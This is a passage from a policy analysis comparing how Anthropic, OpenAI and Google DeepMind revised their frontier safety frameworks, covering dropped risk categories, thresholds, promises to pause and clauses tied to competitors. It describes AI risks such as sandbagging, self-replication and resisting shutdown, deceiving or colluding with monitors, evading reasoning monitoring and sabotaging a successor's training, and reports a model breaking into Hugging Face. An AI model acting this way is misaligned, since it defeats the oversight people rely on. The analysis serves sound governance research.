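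OpenAI's argument about severity is therefore convincing for the lower levels of persuasion but not for the highest. OpenAI might have had a better case if it had argued that persuasion is hard to measure, since its criteria also require a risk to be measurable, but it did not. In 2023 it tested for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion, and the 2025 text mentions both abilities under other headings. The framework no longer covers mass persuasion of the public.

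Five months later, Google DeepMind added a CCL for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues describe a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that reaches this level. It evidently thinks that manipulation can cause severe harm and that it can test for the ability. Anthropic took a third position in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It recognized the risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability not yet well enough understood to include.

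OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentioned election interference and influence operations. The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the PF does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But it sets out three capability tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

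This restored the subject but not the rule in the 2023 framework, which barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored high on persuasion after safeguards. In the 2026 document, OpenAI promises in general terms not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the document has no tier for manipulation, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI would consider the risk from manipulation too high.

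### OpenAI's Tracked and Research Categories

The 2025 PF divides risks into two groups. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each of these, OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds, tests every model that the framework covers before deployment, and publishes results for major releases. The five Research Categories are:

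- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or colluding with the models that monitor it;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

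OpenAI promises to study these five risks, work on ways to measure them and share summaries of its findings where feasible. A risk that moves from the first group to the second loses its thresholds, its routine tests and the duties that follow from a threshold, including the requirement to have adequate safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each risk in the second group. If a model could act alone over long periods and also had High capability in a Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. If a model was sandbagging, OpenAI would find a better test or assume a cautious upper limit for its abilities. For self-replication, the response is to make it a Tracked Category. OpenAI doesn't specify test results that would trigger any of these steps.

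This leaves misalignment with little firm coverage. AI Lab Watch points out that cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which a High result triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI has since gone further in practice than its framework requires. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company now requires automated monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

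OpenAI's main reasons for moving nuclear and radiological weapons are that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialized equipment, that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot would be the deciding factor. But the argument about secrecy also means that even a severe risk can lose its threshold because a company can't measure it. OpenAI says it still builds safeguards against requests for help with such weapons and tests how well its models refuse. The 2026 governance document again includes nuclear and radiological weapons in a larger weapons category, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

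OpenAI also moved thresholds within the categories it kept. In 2023, a model was rated High on weapons if it helped an expert develop any new threat, because OpenAI saw even a weak new threat as a warning of worse ones. In the 2025 version, High covers only help for novices with known threats. Helping an expert develop a new threat counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also deleted a part of the old Critical definition that covered models able to help anyone, trained or not, make a known weapon.

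In cybersecurity, OpenAI made its top threshold, Critical, easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", whereas the new one requires this only for many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model at this level, and its description of Astra's abilities closely follows the new wording. Exploiting many systems would not have met the 2023 requirement to exploit all software projects, though Astra might have qualified under another part of that definition, which concerned novel attack strategies. The change therefore probably made OpenAI's framework stricter in the one category where a model has since reached Critical.

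### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Before version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model required ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use any of them. The equivalent threshold in version 3.0 covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for these weapons but makes no such promise for nuclear or radiological ones. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not explain the change and suggests that the company may now consider nuclear and radiological risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

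Versions 3.1 to 3.4 did not restore them. The closest substitute is a category for automated research in fields that could disrupt international security, such as weapons development. But Anthropic says its evaluations will cover only AI research for now.

In version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached it by significantly helping a team to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current text, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists that the team would otherwise have to recruit. This is a harder test of ability, but the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

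The RSP never had a threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might call for stronger safeguards, and cyber operations was the only entry. Anthropic said it would consult experts, test its models before or after release, record important results and consider giving access to the most capable ones in stages. It intended to use this work to decide on a threshold and safeguards in a later version. Version 3.0 contains no such decision. Anthropic removed the entry and the promise to keep a list, and neither has returned.

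The immediate loss was small because the list required investigation but no safeguards. However, the list also gave Anthropic a regular way to add new risks to the policy. OpenAI had introduced its Research Categories, which serve a similar purpose, only ten months before Anthropic dropped its list. Anthropic must now explain in each Risk Report how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can then question an omission, but the company does not have to study any particular new risk.

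The two companies also set different bars for how severe a harm must be. Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but might not meet Anthropic's. This may explain the omission, though Anthropic has not said so. A model that attacked computers on its own initiative could still fall under Anthropic's rules on misalignment, but helping a human hacker would not by itself put a model over any threshold in the RSP.

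### From self-replication to deception

The first frameworks all covered the risk that a model might survive on its own by acquiring money or computing power and copying itself. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies lowered the status of this risk. In October, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint, so that a model that reached it would face more tests but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities would require ASL-3. Google DeepMind removed its autonomy CCL in February 2025, and OpenAI moved self-replication to its Research Categories in April because it considered its account of the threat too immature for a Tracked Category.

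Google DeepMind replaced autonomy with two exploratory levels for what it called instrumental reasoning. Flynn and colleagues describe these as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively". In version 3.0, the company focused instead on models that can accelerate AI research. It reasoned that such models might take unrequested actions, and that a developer would probably build them into its own work, where they could do the most damage. Version 3.1 added the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

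Over these versions, Google DeepMind's main concern shifted from whether a model could survive outside the company to whether it could escape human control, including inside the company. Under the current framework, a model that could earn money and copy itself but could not hide its actions would not reach a capability level for those abilities alone. Losing the autonomy CCL mattered little in practice, because FSF 1.0 had assigned no safeguards to it, whereas the stealth TCL does carry some duties.

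Anthropic made a similar move in February 2026 with a category for high-stakes sabotage, which it later renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers AI systems that have wide access and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. This threshold is low, but Anthropic firmly commits only to describing the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will be able to show that such sabotage will not happen.

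OpenAI covers misalignment and loss of control in three documents. Its Preparedness Framework treats deception and sabotage as research topics. Its governance framework adds tiers for loss of control. The second tier describes a model that can reliably evade many kinds of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI considers these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. The reports give outsiders evidence of what has gone wrong, but they do not set a level of ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards.

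### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

All three companies have kept automated AI research as a risk category, but Anthropic has changed its definition the most. Version 2.1 of its framework had two thresholds, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI scaling. Version 3.0 had a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

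Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably results from automated AI research. Anthropic considers this to have happened if:

- it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate;
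- automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
- the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company would need an 81-fold gain in one year to double its rate.

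The second baseline matters when progress from other sources is slowing. Suppose the best rate without AI's help had been ninefold a year, but would now be only threefold because the easy discoveries had run out. If AI researchers brought the rate back up to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, since threefold annual gains take two years to reach ninefold. But progress would be no faster than before, so the second route would not be met. Anthropic settled this point in version 3.4, explaining that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and that steady progress might simply continue. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research without meeting this part of the definition.

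The word "expects" also makes the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic can act on a forecast, as it did in November 2026. Google, by contrast, now requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If the companies measured progress in the same way, Anthropic would reach its threshold of double speed long before OpenAI reached fivefold speed.

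Anthropic and OpenAI also reduced what they must do at an earlier stage of automation. Anthropic's old threshold for entry-level research required ASL-3 security and an argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic had also promised to write sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That kind of reporting continues under the new misalignment category, but Anthropic dropped the promise to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

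At OpenAI, a model now rates High on self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for this level is stronger security. In 2023, a model that could do similarly advanced research tasks would have scored high on autonomy, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards lowered the score.

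### Whether the lists became more alike

The three companies' lists of risks converged a little between October 2024, after RSP 2.0 came out, and December 2026, mostly on misalignment. All three had thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research at both dates, and Google DeepMind's addition of chemical weapons slightly increased the overlap. By December 2026, all three also described the danger of models that deceive their overseers, and none still treated self-replication as a threshold in its own right.

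The three companies did not get closer on the other risks. Only Google DeepMind now has a threshold that covers nuclear weapons, whereas previously Anthropic and OpenAI had one and Google DeepMind did not. Only OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion, and only Google DeepMind now has one for manipulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. The lists look more similar if OpenAI's governance framework is counted, since it names both manipulation and nuclear weapons, but it sets no level for either at which the company must act.

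Dropping a category reduced the companies' commitments in some cases. OpenAI dropped its ban on releasing highly persuasive models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic dropped required safeguards for models that could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. These commitments would have applied only once a model reached the relevant level, so removing them did not necessarily change how either company treated its existing models. The reductions for automated AI research may matter more, because when Anthropic removed its old threshold, it could no longer easily rule out that its models had reached it.

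## What became of the promises to stop

For the risks that stayed on a company's list, a threshold is only as useful as the action it triggers. The hardest case is a model that reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The frameworks deal with it through three kinds of duty:

- A duty to stop requires the company to halt training, withdraw a model or delete it.
- A duty to have safeguards first forbids a particular step, usually a release, until protections are in place.
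- A duty to explain lets the company go ahead but requires it to publish its reasons.

These duties overlap because a company barred from training a model without better security has to stop training if it lacks that security. A rule that covers only releases can delay a launch, but it lets the company keep training the model and use it internally. A rule about training can also delay every later model. A duty to explain places little burden on the company unless readers find the explanation poor.

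### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two.

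RSP 1.0 had separate rules for training and use. Anthropic had to put containment measures, mainly security, in place before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It had to add deployment measures before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Its tests were meant to raise an alarm slightly before a model reached the next level. If the containment measures were ready when the alarm came, Anthropic would activate them and carry on. Otherwise, it had to pause training and investigate:

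- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

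Anthropic promised to stop first and investigate afterwards, so even a false alarm would delay its work. The rule was milder for models already on the market. If one turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected rarely to have to withdraw a model completely.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind made a similar promise in its first framework. Anthropic's board could still amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company said it could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe.

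### Interim measures and the deletion of weights

RSP 2.0, from October 2024, gave Anthropic an alternative to stopping. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler to put in place than the full standard but gave "the same level of assurance". For a model in use, Anthropic might block some answers, switch to a weaker model for dangerous subjects or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, it might keep the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two officers had to share their plan with the board and the Trust but did not need approval from either.

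If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. For security problems that interim measures could not fix, it promised that "we will delete model weights". In 2023 it had promised only to discuss deletion. The new promise was the most drastic in any of the three companies' frameworks, since deleting the weights destroys the result of an entire training run. Anthropic wrote that such steps "should rarely be necessary".

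A separate rule covered the training of new models. Once one model required the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic would not train others "with comparable or greater capabilities" until it had met that standard and established that the standard was sufficient. The company would compare the models during training and pause if the new one became as capable as the existing one. This rule had no exception for interim measures. On a literal reading, Anthropic might have been able to keep an existing model on an isolated network, but not train an equally capable one. However, the rule depended only on security, so if Anthropic had strong security but weak protection against misuse, it could continue training and hold back the release.

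Under RSP 2.0, Anthropic no longer had to stop as soon as it found a gap, as it did under RSP 1.0, because it could try to close the gap with temporary measures. But if those measures failed, the new text was more definite about what had to happen. The policy also required less preparation for a pause. Instead of planning its finances for one, the company would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" and run exercises for emergencies.

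Anthropic kept the interim rules in version 2.1, and in version 2.2, from May 2025, it still promised to pause training and delete weights. But version 2.2 loosened the security standard that Anthropic had to meet. Previously, the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they did not significantly affect the risk. The easier standard still makes a stop less likely, even though Anthropic kept its promise to stop in the policy.

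### From a promise to a freedom

In February 2026 Anthropic published RSP 3.0 without the promises to pause training, withdraw models or delete weights. The news site Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it would no longer keep its 2023 commitment. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in some situations, but only when certain conditions about its rivals also hold.

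Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what should follow from it. The company's duty is mainly to explain its decisions in Risk Reports, and it can do so after making them. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic determined that a model already in use inside the company posed significant new risks, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of them. Version 3.3 revised the rules for these updates.

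Version 3.0 also let Anthropic either keep to the safeguards described in its reports or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic was supposed to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes did not significantly increase risk, but it could often drop a safeguard and still satisfy the policy by reporting the change.

Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, saying it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. At the threshold for automated AI research, it also says it will take steps such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. But it doesn't make further training or release conditional on completing these steps, and it says it cannot by itself guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

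In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 of its policy saying that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even when the policy did not require a pause. Anthropic wrote on its website that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thinks them appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. The company said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

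That is right, but the sentence adds little, because any company is already free to pause. The 2023 promise mattered because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue. Outsiders could hardly prove that the company had failed to consider something strongly. The freedom to pause is broader than the old duty in one respect, since it covers dangers for which the policy has no threshold.

The changes that Anthropic lists for versions 3.2 and 3.3 don't restore a duty to pause.

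### OpenAI's limits on release and development

In 2023, OpenAI committed to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. These limits also applied to forecast risk. OpenAI promised that if it expected a model to reach high risk, "we will not continue with deployment of that model" until safeguards brought its risk score down. This wording covered models already on the market as well as planned releases.

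OpenAI also said it needed "dependable evidence" that a model with critical risk before safeguards would not start tasks at that risk level unless explicitly told to. This was one of the most demanding conditions in any of the early frameworks, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says more generally that its approach to Critical models must be robust to misalignment.

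OpenAI's 2025 framework still requires safeguards before the release of a High model and during the development of a Critical one. A High model also needs suitable security during development. For each of the three Tracked Categories, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Neither Google DeepMind's nor Anthropic's current framework contains an equally plain instruction to stop that doesn't depend on rivals.

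This instruction has limits. It appears in a column of "safeguard guidelines", and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is easier than building them. The requirement to have them in place comes from the separate rule on adequate safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

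The development rule did not clearly become weaker in 2025. The 2023 rule let OpenAI keep developing, but not release, a model that still posed high risk after safeguards. The 2025 rule calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk even during development, which could require more than the old limit but is vaguer. OpenAI would clearly have broken the 2023 rule if it had kept developing a model that it scored as critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and its chief executive or a delegate is explicitly responsible for "accepting any residual risks", so a leader who accepts a serious risk can still be following the framework.

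The 2025 rules are weaker for a model that customers already use. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards, but not to withdraw the model in the meantime. OpenAI could still decide to withdraw it, and the board can reverse management's decisions, but the 2023 wording made the consequence explicit.

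### Google DeepMind's hold and its safety cases

In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold" development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if safeguards were not ready in time. Those tests could show that the warning had come too early. Anthropic's policy also allowed for false alarms, but it required Anthropic to stop training while it checked whether an alarm was false.

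Either response had to "ensure models will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations". If better tests had confirmed the danger while security was still inadequate, Google DeepMind could probably have kept that promise only by stopping, so its first framework was closer to Anthropic's than the choice of responses suggests. But the company had not decided what security was appropriate for any CCL, so nobody could have shown that a model lacked it. The promise was also barely in effect before version 2.0 replaced it in February 2025.

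In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if available safeguards were insufficient, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The company no longer had to either impose a hold or take another step that would keep models from reaching a CCL unprotected. But it accepted a firmer rule on release, under which a model that had reached a misuse CCL could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. That rule did not cover training, and the security levels for each CCL were only recommendations.

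Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended the approval rule to all external releases and to large-scale internal use of models that could dangerously accelerate AI research. By version 3.1, the sentence about a hold had disappeared from the rules on managing risk. Google DeepMind now lists the conditions under which it considers a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". They treat training and use quite differently:

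- For misuse, safeguards on what users can do with the model are required only for external releases.
- For a model that accelerates or automates AI research, safeguards are also required for high-risk internal use, but not for further development.
- Security matters for development too. The company can apply the level it recommends or decide that its existing security is adequate on other grounds, including a comparison with how well others protect similar models.

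This amounts to a weak safeguards-first rule for training. If security is inadequate, the conditions for acceptable risk are not met, and the company presumably should not continue. But Google DeepMind does not say that it would pause, and the company itself decides whether security is adequate. Its rule on release is clearer. A model that reaches a threshold may not go to outside users until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. If the model has reached a CCL, that decision includes a safety case.

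It is hard to tell who would make this decision at Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of its framework refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but does not name a body or an officer. Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI gives it to its chief executive or a delegate. Outsiders therefore know whom to hold responsible at those two companies, though this doesn't make the companies' decisions stricter.

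### The same model under each framework

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model when tests show it could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company has not yet secured the weights against theft. The table shows what the main versions of the frameworks would require.

| Framework | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | Pause until the containment measures are in place | None until experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model |
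| RSP 2.0 to 2.2 | Pause until security meets ASL-3; delete the weights if interim security fails | None without ASL-3 safeguards or equivalent interim measures |
| RSP 3.0 onwards | Maintain ASL-3 security; no order to pause | Maintain ASL-3 protections and explain the remaining risk |
| PF Beta | Harden security; no order to pause | None until the risk after safeguards is medium or below |
| PF 2 | Meet the High security standard; no order to pause | None until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
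| FSF 1.0 | Hold, or take other steps such as better tests | Same choice, but no release without appropriate safeguards |
| FSF 2.0 | May hold | No general release until a governance body approves the safety case |
| FSF 3.1 | Continue if the company judges its security adequate | No external release until the governance function accepts the risk |

OpenAI never promised as much as Anthropic did about training a model like this. Its 2023 framework limited development only at the "critical" level, which was much higher. At the "high" level, it required stronger security but did not require a pause if that security was late. Since 2026, Anthropic's position on training such a model has been close to OpenAI's 2023 position.

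OpenAI's 2023 rules also barred the release of a model that remained highly persuasive after safeguards, a risk for which Anthropic had no threshold. They were easier to apply too, because each model received a score and each score had a fixed consequence. But Anthropic's promise was stronger, because it took effect at a lower level of danger and covered training.

OpenAI now has the strictest wording of the three for a model that can fully automate AI research. It would have to halt development if it had not specified its Critical safeguards. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3, which it had not yet defined. It promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. Today Anthropic would have to carry out the measures it lists for this threshold and explain the risk, but it would have to stop only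 if one of its conditions about rivals applied. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's fourth security level for such a model, but says that the whole industry must adopt it.

### Did all three companies give up hard commitments?

The table below shows which of the three duties each company still has.

| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop | Only in situations that depend on rivals | At Critical, until it has specified the safeguards | None stated |
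| To have safeguards first | Must maintain ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Before external release and high-risk internal use |
| To explain | Regular public Risk Reports that weigh risks against benefits | Public test results and reasons for major releases | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

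The claim is true of Anthropic, which made the broadest promise to stop, retained a version of it for more than two years and then removed it. Anthropic replaced the promise mainly with a duty to explain, and its Risk Reports go further than anything the other two companies promise to publish.

The claim is only partly right about OpenAI, which has mostly kept the same kind of duty but narrowed what it covers. The company must still put safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches its High capability level, and its framework still includes an instruction to halt at the Critical level. But these duties no longer cover persuasion, nuclear weapons or self-replication, and OpenAI has more freedom to decide when a safeguard is good enough. GovAI described Anthropic's old policy as a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, and that description still fits part of OpenAI's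 framework.

Google DeepMind had less to give up because it had never been obliged to choose a hold over other steps. It weakened its wording on a hold in 2025 and had dropped it by April 2026. Over the same period, it added a rule that someone must approve the remaining risk before a dangerous model goes to outside users, so its promises about release are firmer than they were in 2024.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which still have broad safeguards-first rules, promise less explanation than Anthropic does. Explanation matters because each company judges for itself whether it has met its rule, which at OpenAI means safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk and at Google DeepMind means risk that is "acceptable". OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind major releases, along with information about its safeguards if a model is above High, but it may summarize or redact what it publishes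 to protect its intellectual property. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only if a model at a CCL poses a material public danger that the company has not mitigated. If its governance function wrongly accepts a risk, the company will therefore see no such danger to report.

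## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

All three companies' frameworks say that their own requirements can depend on what other developers do. Most of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds given what is already available. If people can already get the same help with a weapon from a rival's poorly protected model, releasing another such model may add little danger. Absolute risk is the harm a model could do regardless of what else is available.

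### The order in which the clauses appeared

Anthropic wrote a clause tying safeguards to competitors' actions before OpenAI did. OpenAI's clause, published in April 2025, drew strong criticism. GovAI notes that Anthropic's 2023 policy contained only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as one that "a clearly bad actor" might cause.

In October 2024, Anthropic used a footnote to RSP 2.0 to extend the exception beyond bad actors. It now applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk, so it might lower its required safeguards. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The footnote is attached to a sentence about amending the policy,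 which suggests that Anthropic would have needed its board's approval and would have had to publish the new text.

Google DeepMind followed in February 2025, writing in the introduction to FSF 2.0 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This was the broadest of the early clauses because it covered the whole framework and set no conditions. In the September 2025 version, the company removed the sentence but made comparisons with other companies' models part of its release decisions.

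OpenAI's clause came two months after Google DeepMind's first one. Anthropic replaced its footnote in February 2026 with a different arrangement.

### OpenAI's three conditions

Section 4.3 of the 2025 Preparedness Framework applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI can do this only if:

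- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

No other clause sets such demanding conditions for lowering safeguards. But the minimum in the third condition depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet that condition with very weak safeguards, and only its own judgment of the overall risk would require stronger ones. Section 4.3 does not name a decision-maker, so OpenAI's usual procedure presumably applies.

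OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting these conditions. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, one factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", so it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. This part of the framework does not require an announcement or safeguards better than the rival's. OpenAI could therefore conclude that modest safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk because a similar model is already available, and never use section 4.3. The text allows this reading, which would make section 4.3 almost redundant, but OpenAI may not intend it.

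### Google DeepMind's comparisons

Google DeepMind has no separate competitor clause, but since version 3.0 of its framework, comparisons with other models have been part of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. When assessing misuse risk, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same critical capability level (CCL) with less effective safeguards. If so, it reasons, its own release is "less likely to materially increase risk". It may also accept less security than it recommends if its model is at least as well protected as similar models.

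FSF 2.0 already allowed Google DeepMind to adjust its recommended security levels, but its example was a model no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The example in version 3.0 instead refers to other models with "weaker security applied", which is a worse reason to relax security than a record without known harm.

Google DeepMind does not specify what evidence about a rival's safeguards its governance function needs before approving a release, and it has no duty to tell the public that a comparison affected the decision. The company kept both comparisons in version 3.1.

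### Anthropic's lower starting point

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite reversed how its safeguards depend on competitors. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The most demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic no longer needs an exception to avoid them.

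Anthropic still has to explain itself if it relies on marginal risk. Under RSP 3.0, Anthropic must add four subjects to its Risk Report if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
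- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

These subjects are in addition to the approval the board and the Trust must give when marginal risk plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to total risk. This makes it harder to present a dangerous model as safe merely because other models are just as dangerous.

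The table compares the clauses that let a company do less, or go ahead despite a high risk, because of its rivals.

| | RSP 2.0 | PF 2 | FSF 3.0 and 3.1 | RSP 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A similar public model has weaker safeguards or security | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk |
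| Who decides | Apparently the board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed governance function for releases | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| What the company must show | A serious risk from the rival | Confirmed facts about the rival and no meaningful rise in overall risk | An acceptable level of risk | A comparison with rivals, and the benefits of going ahead |
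| Whether it must tell the public | Yes, about the overall risk | Yes, under section 4.3 | No | Yes, in a Risk Report that it may redact |
| What floor remains | None stated | Better safeguards than the rival's | Whatever the company judges acceptable | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons |

The triggers also differ in timing. Anthropic's 2024 footnote could apply before a rival had built a dangerous model. OpenAI must wait until such a model exists, and Google DeepMind's comparison of safeguards on use requires a publicly available one.

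### Anthropic's three scenarios

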